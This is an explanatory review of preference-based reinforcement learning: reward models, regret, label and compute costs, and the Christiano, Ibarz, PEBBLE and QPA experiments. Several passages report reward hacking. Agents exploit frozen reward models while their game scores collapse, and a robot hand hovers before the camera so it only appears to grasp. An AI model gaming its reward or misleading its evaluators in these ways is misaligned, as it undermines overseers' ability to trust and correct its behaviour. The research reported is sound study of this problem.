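# The practical costs of learning policies from human preference comparisons

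## Learning from comparisons and the costs to count

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes code that gives the agent a numerical reward after each action. Preference-based methods replace that code with comparisons, usually made by people but sometimes by another AI system. Researchers have applied these methods to video games and robots, and AI companies use them to turn raw language models into usable assistants, where the approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the broader term because it also covers corrections, advice and other kinds of feedback.

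A single comparison takes a few seconds, but training an agent to behave well from many comparisons can take a day of computing and millions of steps of practice. Methods differ widely in which stages require that computing and practice.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Suppose a delivery van has to travel from one cell of a grid to another. The van's position is the state, and its possible moves, one cell up, down, left or right, are the actions. Each move brings a reward of −1 until the van arrives, so the van gets the highest total reward by taking a shortest route.

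A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. In modern work it is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. A rollout is new behaviour produced by running the policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and a rollout is a new piece of text it writes.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Many methods also discount, or shrink, later rewards, but the van example doesn't need this. A value function gives the expected total future reward from a state under a given policy. A state five moves from the destination has a value of −5 under a policy that drives straight there, and a lower value under one that wanders. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state. Policy improvement is the reinforcement learning step that searches for a policy that scores well on a reward. It works largely by trial and error,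 so it tends to use a great many rollouts.

### Why people compare behaviours

A reward of −1 per move takes one line of code, but rewards for some tasks are harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how. A rough substitute often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

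*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) traces the difficulty of designing a reward to four problems. An agent can exploit the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt may cover the dirt up. A reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these are hard to balance. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer treatment problem, call for an infinite penalty, which the standard algorithms can't handle, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite one. When several aims compete, someone has to decide how much weight to give each, usually by trying several weightings and comparing the results.

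People can sometimes demonstrate a task instead, but if a robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's, they may recognise good movement without being able to produce it. They could also reward the agent by hand as it practises, but practice takes hundreds or thousands of hours, and having people watch all of it would be too expensive. Scoring a sample of behaviours is more realistic, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. Their labellers watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds to compare each pair.

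### The logistic preference model

A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. A preference comparison, or label, is one judgement that one of two segments is better than the other. Learning from labels requires some rule that connects them to numbers, and most methods use the same one. Give each segment a score. The probability that a person picks segment A over segment B is then

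P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores, called the Bradley–Terry model after a 1952 paper. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Nobody observes the scores. A neural network, or a simple set of weights, produces them, and training adjusts it until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss:

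loss = −Σ [ μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P) ]

The sum runs over all the labels. P is the predicted probability that the person picks the first segment, and μ is 1 if they did, 0 if they picked the second and ½ if they called it a tie. A prediction of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss whatever the label. A prediction of 98% adds only 0.02 if the person agrees, but 4.02 if they pick the other segment. This large penalty is a problem in practice because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues reduced it by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random.

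### Partial return and regret

The formula does not define the score. The usual choice is partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. Fitting it to labels produces a reward model, a function that gives behaviour a numerical score and can replace a reward that people were unable to write themselves.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, the expected return that a segment gives up against optimal behaviour. The definition needs two other quantities. Let V(s) be the value of state s under an optimal policy, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The optimal advantage of the action is

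A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the negative sum of the optimal advantages of its actions, and the score that goes into the logistic formula is minus the regret. When actions have certain outcomes, the values of the states in between cancel and the sum becomes

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

A small example in Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, separates the two scores. Two segments come from a task like the van's, with a reward of −1 per step, and each lasts two steps. In one the agent moves away from the goal, in the other towards it. Suppose both start five moves out (any distance gives the same regrets):

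| Segment | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

With partial return as the score, the difference is 0 and the formula predicts that people pick each segment half the time. With regret, the difference is 4 and the formula predicts that they pick the segment that approaches the goal with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 98%.

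Partial return and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding at a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another that escapes the wall with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clip, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it is still a bad decision when measured by regret, which is based on expected returns.

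Regret has some experimental support as a description of how people choose, but it assumes that people can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues concede that this assumption is weaker when the labeller lacks expertise. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) go further, arguing that a person who does not know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate how far a segment falls short of it. Their model requires less of the labeller. It adds the rewards inside the segment to a rough estimate of how well the policy shown would do afterwards, which is enough to distinguish the van's two segments.

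The choice of score also affects how much computation training requires. Partial return is a sum of rewards over a few steps. Regret requires optimal values under the current reward estimate, which changes throughout training, so a naive implementation would have to solve the whole task again after every update.

### Three families of methods

Most current methods fall into three families, which differ in what they fit to the preference labels and what they have to run to fit it.

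Reward-model methods with online training follow the pattern that Christiano and colleagues set, in which three processes run in parallel. The policy acts in the environment and improves against the current reward model, the system picks pairs of segments from that behaviour for a person to compare, and the reward model updates to fit all the labels so far. Online training requires fresh rollouts as the policy changes and a full reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO in much of the work on language models. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2022) write in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that reaching the optimal policy this way takes many interactions with the environment and many comparisons.

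Policy-set methods make regret practical to compute. Before looking at any labels, the researcher computes a fixed set of policies and stores each one's successor features, which are the expected future totals of each reward feature when following that policy. Suppose the features are moves and coins, and one policy expects five more moves and one coin from a certain cell. If a move is worth −1, the policy's value there is −4 when a coin is worth 1 and −2 when a coin is worth 3. Neither calculation needs a new rollout. The best value across the set serves as an estimate of the optimal value under any candidate reward, so fitting the labels becomes ordinary supervised learning. The result is a reward function, so policy improvement still has to run on it, but only at the end.

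Direct methods fit the policy to comparisons without learning a separate reward model. The 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues provides one argument for them. If people's choices follow regret, the function that fits their labels approximates the optimal advantage, and an agent with the exact optimal advantage acts optimally by taking the highest-scoring action in each state. Running policy improvement on top of that wastes computation and rollouts. Contrastive preference learning goes further by fitting the policy itself to regret-based preferences. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes it as using a single closed-form loss, with no reward learning or reinforcement learning. For language models, the best-known direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

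Whether a method learns a reward and whether it needs fresh behaviour are separate choices. SP3O, the algorithm of Assmus and colleagues, has no reward model and no critic (the extra network that many algorithms train to estimate values), but in every round it still samples new behaviour from the latest policy and sends new pairs out for comparison. By contrast, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical offline pipeline, in which a reward or preference model learns from the labels and a policy then trains on a fixed dataset with no new rollouts.

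In a 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues had sorted the field by the same kind of choice, grouping algorithms by what they learn from preferences: a policy, a utility function that scores behaviour, or a preference model that predicts which of two actions the expert would favour in a given state. They called policy learning direct, and called utility functions and preference models surrogates because deriving a policy from them takes a further step. Under this scheme, both reward-model and policy-set methods learn utility functions. The survey also recorded each algorithm's assumptions, such as a known model of how the environment responds or the freedom to start the agent in any state.

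At the time, one approach to direct learning ranked candidate policies by having an expert compare their behaviour. It needed many labels because a label about one pair of policies could not be reused for the next pair. Kaufmann and colleagues report that hardly anyone practised direct optimization for a long time, until language-model fine-tuning revived interest in it.

### The costs

Six kinds of cost come up in all of these methods, in very different proportions.

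- Labels and labeller time. The number of labels is the usual headline figure, but it leaves out how long each one takes and what the labeller has to know first. For their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues ended up with 1,812 labels from 50 people. Each person had worked through instructions and practice episodes before judging 40 to 50 pairs, and the researchers discarded the answers of people who did badly on a comprehension test.
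- Interaction with the environment, in steps, frames or episodes of fresh behaviour. This is cheap in a simulator and expensive on a physical robot. For a language model it means generating text.
- Computing time, which covers fitting the labels, policy improvement and anything that has to happen beforehand, such as solving for a set of policies.
- Memory. A reward model is one more network to hold during training, and a critic is another. Language-model methods often add a reference model, the frozen starting copy that keeps training from straying far. Stored experience takes up space as well.
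- Tuning and engineering. Some of this work is easy to overlook. Under partial return, adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves all predictions for segments of equal length unchanged, so labels cannot settle what the constant should be. Yet if the van's −1 per move became +1, its best policy would be never to arrive. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is part of the reason researchers so often force tasks to run for a fixed length.
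- Extra inputs, such as recorded behaviour, policies computed in advance or hand-chosen features. Wirth and colleagues remark that a method which takes its features as given shifts the problem to the user.

### Why savings in one place cost more in another

The trade-off between labels and rollouts is the best documented. Wirth and colleagues describe algorithms that query the expert about every pair of behaviours they generate, which wastes human time. An algorithm can instead optimize fully against its current estimate of the expert's preferences before making any query. This takes far fewer queries, but early estimates are poor, so much of the training is used on behaviour that one earlier query would have ruled out. Christiano and colleagues interleave queries with optimization, which lets the designer set the ratio of labels to rollouts.

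What is compared also affects how the work is divided between the person and the algorithm. Someone who compares two single actions has to foresee their long-term consequences. If the person can do that, the algorithm has little left to compute, since the agent only has to take the preferred action in each state. Someone who compares two whole runs only has to watch what happened, but the algorithm then has to work out which of the many actions led to the result. Comparing segments of runs falls in between. Assmus and colleagues point out that shorter segments are easier to judge, and that having more of them yields more information for the same total length of footage. They also show that their method learns less well when segments are too short or too long.

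The paper lists the drawbacks of a reward model: a more complicated pipeline, additional memory and computing, and concerns about overfitting and about behaviour unlike anything in its training data. But a reward model also pools information across labels, and once fitted it can score any amount of new behaviour without more labels. SP3O has no reward model, so it has to estimate the difference in scores for each pair from that pair's labels alone, by inverting the logistic formula. A single yes-or-no answer is not enough, because an estimated probability of 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite difference, so several evaluators label each pair and the algorithm averages their answers.

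Using other data and more computation can reduce the number of labels needed. Because reward models overfit when there are few labels, Yang and colleagues first train general-purpose representations of the environment on recorded behaviour without rewards, then use comparisons to identify the task. Their method matches or outperforms competing methods with substantially fewer labels, but it requires collecting the recordings and running the pre-training. Reusing an agent's own past experience similarly reduces the interaction needed, but Abdelkareem and colleagues note that the stored experience needs new reward values each time the reward model changes.

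Whether it is more worthwhile to save on computing or labeling depends on their prices, which Christiano and colleagues estimated for their Atari experiments. A day of training on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. Roughly 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already so close, the researchers concluded that further cuts in the number of labels would bring diminishing returns.

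## Training Atari and simulated-robot agents while people compare clips

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on seven Atari games and eight robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each has a built-in reward, such as the game score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure the results. They also removed other clues to the goal. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score on the screen. Robot tasks usually end when the robot falls over, which alone can teach an agent that falling is bad, so they let the tasks continue after a fall.

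### Acting, comparing and refitting

The agent trains while people compare clips and the system refits the reward model. For each pair of clips, a person answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discards the pairs that people can't judge. The agent receives the updated reward model after each refit.

The agent's reward therefore keeps changing, so the researchers used policy gradient algorithms, which had already worked with changing rewards in other research. These algorithms make an action more likely if it led to higher reward than expected. The researchers kept the standard settings, except for the one that controls how much the agent explores, which they changed on the robot tasks. They also rescaled the reward model's output to a fixed average and spread, since the labels leave both more or less arbitrary.

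Labels arrive quickly at first and then more slowly. On Atari, 500 of the 5,500 labels compare clips of an untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate at step T is roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

so it has halved by step 5 million and fallen to a tenth by step 45 million. The early labels give the agent a usable reward to start from, and the later ones cover the situations it reaches as it improves. On Atari the reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carry enough weight.

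### What the labels bought

Many of the experiments used synthetic labels, generated by a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true reward. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (2023) that synthetic feedback is common in this field because user studies are costly and complex. Christiano and colleagues ran experiments with both synthetic and human labels, so their results can show what is lost when people do the labelling.

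On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although their progress was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did clearly better. People had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance turned out to be useful.

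Atari was harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to true-reward training on Pong and BeamRider. They eventually came close on Seaquest and Q\*bert, but never did on Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Human labels helped most in the racing game Enduro. An agent that drives at random seldom overtakes other cars, so it rarely earns the true reward. The labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat the one trained on the true reward.

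The evidence on human labels is limited. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the results with synthetic labels are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers also did the labelling for two of the robot tasks.

People saw very little of what the agents did. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or 0.55%. That is about five hours of play out of more than 900. Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in their conference abstract and at less than 1% in another version of the paper.

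The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. The best known is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which took 900 labels and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during training. The clips shown to the person add up to at most 45 minutes, about 1% of that experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip. They taught another robot to run on one leg with 800 labels, and an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them with about 1,300. The researchers did all of this labelling themselves, so it is less clear how quickly contractors could have taught these behaviours.

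### Choosing which clips to compare

The system keeps an ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the labels, and trains the agent on their average. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, computes each model's probability that a person would pick the first clip, and sends people the pairs on which these probabilities vary most. If the models give 90%, 50% and 10%, any clear answer will be evidence against at least one of them, whereas if all three give 50%, the pair is probably close to a tie.

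Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. In their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure its effect, the agent did worse on some tasks with it than with random pairs. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues dropped the ensemble in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) because selecting by disagreement was no better than selecting at random and slowed down updates to the reward model.

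Later results are mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports that selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement reliably gave better policies than other selection rules on its robot tasks. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) selected the pairs about which their reward model was most uncertain and got only a modest gain over random selection on a simulated running robot. Weak results may occur because the models in an ensemble quickly become alike, as *PB²* (2025) found, after which their disagreements carry little information.

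A better measure might help. Christiano and colleagues suggested choosing pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested a rule of this kind called information gain. It takes the uncertainty of the models' average prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of their individual predictions:

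information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose two models give the first clip a 60% and 40% chance of being preferred in one pair, and a 99% and 79% chance in another. The gap is 20 points both times, so the disagreement rule ranks the pairs equally. But the information gain is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 for the second, because a person choosing the less likely clip in the second pair would be strong evidence against the model that predicted 99%.

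Zhou and Biyik tried several selection rules with five ways of representing uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five. But the reward models from all the active methods led to policies of similar quality, so fitting the labels better didn't improve behaviour. The experiments used only 60 synthetic labels per task and trained policies on recorded data, which is quite different from the Atari setting. An ensemble of five models took about five times as long to train as Zhou and Biyik's own method, which tracks uncertainty in a single model. Ensemble selection is still used, for example in *UBP2* (2026), which ranks pairs by adding the spread of the ensemble's predictions to their average.

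Clip length seems to matter more than how the system selects clips. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned much more per label from longer clips, but less per frame. People need a moment to understand a clip, and beyond that the time they take grows roughly in proportion to its length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which this was true. Adikari and colleagues compared clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps, with 300 labels from each simulated teacher. Agents trained on shorter clips learned faster at first but soon levelled off, and clip length made a larger difference than selecting uncertain pairs did.

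### Why labels have to keep arriving

In another ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. This would be much more convenient, since nobody would have to be available to compare clips while the agent trained, but the results were poor. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

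A reward model learns from behaviour people have already seen, but training then changes that behaviour. Suppose a robot should run at up to 5 metres per second, and anything faster is dangerous. An untrained robot can barely reach 2, so in the early clips faster is always better. A reward model can fit those labels perfectly and still give its highest reward to a robot running at 10. Training then pushes the robot towards speeds for which the model has no data. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe the same process in the Pong agents. Without new labels, the reward model has to estimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, and where its estimate is too high, the agent learns the wrong behaviour.

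The robot needs a few comparisons from the speeds it has just reached, and more labels of slow running would not help. Online training provides these comparisons because the system draws clips from current behaviour, so people can mark down a bad habit soon after it appears.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more formally that if a reward model is too simple to represent exactly what people want, its best fit depends on which behaviour the labels cover. As the policy moves away from that behaviour, even unlimited labels of the old behaviour may not lead to the best policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models. Collecting labels on behaviour closer to the current policy's can reduce the mismatch, but the paper does not derive a rule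 for how many labels to collect.

A reward model can also fail when it is reused after a successful run. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their best runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. No game showed a significant improvement, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They exploited loopholes in the reward model, so their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. The researchers saw this problem, called reward hacking, persist only when the reward model was frozen. While labels were still coming in, scores sometimes dropped temporarily but then recovered.

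*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) looked for the cause using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers gave the original agent between 1 million and 8 million steps of practice, with the same number of labels each time. With more practice, the agent improved, but the reward model became worse at training new agents. After 8 million steps, most of the clips in the dataset showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to tell good running from very good running, and had too few examples of how a beginner gets from bad to good. They didn't see this effect in a much smaller grid task, so it may depend on the environment.

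This means that a reward model may need more labels before it can train another agent. An ensemble of reward models may help, even if their disagreements aren't useful for choosing clips. In a small two-room task, McKinney and colleagues found that single reward models often gave absurdly high rewards in the room the original agent had seldom visited, and new agents sometimes went there and stayed. Averaging five models reduced these errors, and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

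### Demonstrations and mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues also tried to get more out of each hour of human time. Comparisons convey only a few hundred bits an hour, and they are of little use if the agent never does anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the player must complete a long series of moves before scoring any points, and an agent trained on preference labels alone made no progress.

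To solve this, they began with recordings of an expert player. The agent first learns to imitate these, and then people compare clips of its play as before. In some runs, the system also generated extra labels automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better. The recordings for each game last between 12 and 84 minutes at the researchers' rate of 15 steps per second, while people need about nine hours to provide all 6,800 labels.

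Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations also helped greatly on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but helped little on most of the other games. On Enduro, the expert drove poorly, and imitation held the agent back.

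Even with demonstrations, labels could not always replace the score. On Seaquest the agent averaged about 500 points, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward. It never learned to bring its submarine up for air. One difficulty is that a label does not record how much better the preferred clip is. Rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100, and the reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include other pairs that fall in between.

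More labels did not reliably help either. Ibarz and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, DQN, which learns from stored experience, and they compared their scores without demonstrations with those from 2017, for which the algorithm was A3C:

| Game | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
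| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

On Beamrider and Enduro, changing the algorithm made far more difference than adding thousands of labels. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since results varied from run to run.

The contractors also mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Well-meant labels could also do harm. In Pong and Breakout, people prioritised hitting the ball, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting it drop and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between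 the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team had to add thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

### The bill for one run

Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost $25 for computing and $36 for labels, or about $61 in total at 2017 prices. The machine had 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card, and cost roughly $700 a month to rent. Labels cost more than computing even though people saw less than 1% of the agent's play.

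That estimate covers a single successful run. It excludes the time contractors spent reading the instructions and the five minutes they played each game before labelling. Labelling can also be slower. Ibarz and colleagues counted 750 labels an hour. At that rate, 5,000 labels would take nearly seven hours instead of five and cost about $48 instead of $36. Their contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, while the agent completed around 12 of its 500 rounds of training, so a full run takes more than ten days and somebody has to be available throughout.

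The larger omission is the work of getting the system running. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rebuilding the 2017 method as a side project. The project took eight months instead of the expected three, and used about $850 of rented computing as well as free computing time on a university cluster. A single Pong run cost only about $5, but results varied so much that each experiment needed several runs with different random seeds. On one toy task, settings that had seemed fine worked one time in three.

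Rahtz spent a couple of months finding a single fault. The code scaled rewards and pixel values incorrectly, but the reward model still predicted the labels accurately, so there was no sign of the problem. Getting the system to work on even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

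## Reusing past experience to need fewer labels

Christiano and colleagues' agents learned from their latest behaviour and then discarded it. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) had the agent keep all its experience and learn from it repeatedly. An agent that learns more from each step needs less practice. It also tends to need fewer labels, because people have to keep comparing clips for as long as its behaviour keeps changing.

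### Why a changing reward makes reuse difficult

The 2017 agents used on-policy algorithms, which estimate how to improve a policy from actions that the same policy has just taken. Suppose a robot used to turn left 90% of the time and now does so 10% of the time. Old recordings of the robot show mostly left turns, so an average over them is a poor estimate of how well the new policy does. The algorithm therefore needs a new batch of behaviour after each round of updates.

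PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions an older policy chose. It stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. From these it trains a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking an action in a state and following the current policy afterwards. For each stored step, training moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

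where γ, here 0.99, discounts later rewards. SAC also adds a bonus for varied actions. The next state is a fact about the environment, whichever policy chose the action, so SAC can learn from the same step many times.

The stored reward, however, can become outdated, because it came from the reward model at the time. Suppose an early reward model gives 0.8 to a robot that slides forward on its knees, and a later one, trained on more labels, gives 0.1. The store then holds both rewards for nearly the same movement, and the Q-function learns something in between. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms. PEBBLE instead recalculates every stored reward each time the reward model changes, which takes some computation but no new labels or interaction.

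### How PEBBLE works

Before anyone labels anything, the agent explores for 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes. Its reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest stored state, so it gets more reward for reaching unfamiliar states. An untrained agent moves at random, and people would find it hard to say which of two clips of random movement is better. After exploration, the clips they compare show more varied and coherent behaviour.

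On the walking and running tasks, the system then pauses every 20,000 steps to collect a batch of comparisons, refits three reward models to all the labels so far, and uses them to recompute the reward for every stored step. SAC then continues training on the new rewards. The exploratory steps stay in the store and get new rewards too, so they also help the policy learn the task.

Lee and colleagues found that relabelling alone significantly improved the results on a simulated four-legged robot, and that adding exploration improved them further. They also added exploration to an on-policy method, which helped on two of three tasks, but that method could not reuse the exploratory steps to train its policy.

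### Results with simulated labels

For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, and called it Preference PPO. A program labelled the pairs according to the true reward. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO with up to 2,100 labels did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

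Christiano and colleagues came close to true-reward training with 700 labels on different robot tasks, so a budget of 1,400 is not low in itself. PEBBLE's advantage is clearest when both methods face the same task. On two of the tasks, PEBBLE uses its 1,400 labels in ten batches over about 200,000 steps. The labels cover up to 140,000 steps of footage, so the labeller may see more than half of what the agent does in that period, compared with less than 1% in the Atari experiments.

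Robotic manipulation took many more labels. The budgets for four tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a window, were 2,500 to 10,000 labels. For opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole, they were 25,000 and 50,000. A person would need about 67 hours to provide 50,000 labels at the 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues counted. PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all six tasks, but that much labelling seems impractical for a task as simple as opening a drawer.

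### Behaviours taught by people

In separate experiments, the researchers spent at most an hour per behaviour labelling one-second clips themselves. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 labels, a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and Hopper to do a backflip with 50, far fewer than the 900 Christiano and colleagues had used for the backflip. Both teams judged the result by eye, though, and the labellers knew the method well.

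Human labels also corrected a fault in a hand-written reward. A two-legged robot called Walker had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 labels, it learned to walk on both legs.

Most preference-learning research on robots uses simulated labels, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). These labels contain no mistakes unless the researcher adds some. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) made 10% of the labels wrong on two manipulation tasks, and success rates fell sharply. The Atari contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, so a label budget that is sufficient with a simulated labeller may be too small with a real one.

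*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a rare test with human labellers. Five volunteers labelled pairs for a task in which a robot opens a window. They gave 20 labels every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in total. PEBBLE performed poorly with this number of labels. The paper's own method did better, but it used the labels to correct a rough hand-written reward, so someone still had to do some reward design.

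### Storage, computing and extra networks

PEBBLE has to store its past experience in memory. For the four-legged robot, each stored step consists of 129 numbers, so a million steps take about half a gigabyte. Camera images would take far more. Relabelling takes little computation, because each reward model is a small network and has to score only about a million stored steps in total over ten batches of labels.

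During training the system holds a policy, a Q-function, a slowly updated copy of the Q-function and three reward models. Each reward model for these tasks has only three layers. Hu, Li and colleagues warn in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that an ensemble could take too much compute if each reward model were as large as a language model.

The three reward models help choose which pairs to show. By default, PEBBLE picks pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. This rule and the older disagreement rule both beat random selection on the four-legged robot, but neither helped on the simpler walking and running tasks.

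### Labels for behaviour the agent has abandoned

Because PEBBLE keeps old experience, it may select a clip from any point in the past, whereas an on-policy agent can only show people what it does now. Hu and colleagues found that PEBBLE often selects behaviour that the current policy would hardly ever produce, a problem they called query-policy misalignment. A label on such a clip may make the reward model more accurate overall without helping the current policy improve.

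They illustrated this with an agent that has to cross a square to reach a goal in the opposite corner, with a budget of only eight labels. Both random selection and the disagreement rule mostly chose clips from parts of the square that the current policy didn't visit. When the system chose clips only from recent behaviour, the agent learned much faster.

There is also a mathematical argument. Suppose that, over the states and actions the current policy visits, the reward model is wrong by at most ε on average, and the Q-function adds an estimation error of at most α. The average error in the estimated returns is then at most

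ε / (1 − γ) + α

When γ is 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can produce an error of 1 in the return. The bound doesn't include errors in places the policy never visits, so labels that correct only those errors can't lower it.

The remedy, called QPA, takes about 20 lines of code on top of PEBBLE. It chooses pairs at random from the latest runs, usually the last ten, and draws half of each training batch from the same runs. It also cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label, and uses one reward model instead of three. The scores below are averages over five runs with a simulated labeller:

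| Task | Labels | SAC with true reward | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 803 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 653 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 670 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 503 | 28 | 79 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 467 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 92% | 58% | 65% |

A cost per label can be misleading. In the humanoid experiments, neither method taught the robot much with 5,000 labels, but both came fairly close to true-reward training with 10,000. Some of QPA's advantage may be due to chance, since the standard deviation across runs on the drawer task was over 40 percentage points for both methods. The evidence is stronger for Walker, where changing only the choice of pairs improved PEBBLE considerably.

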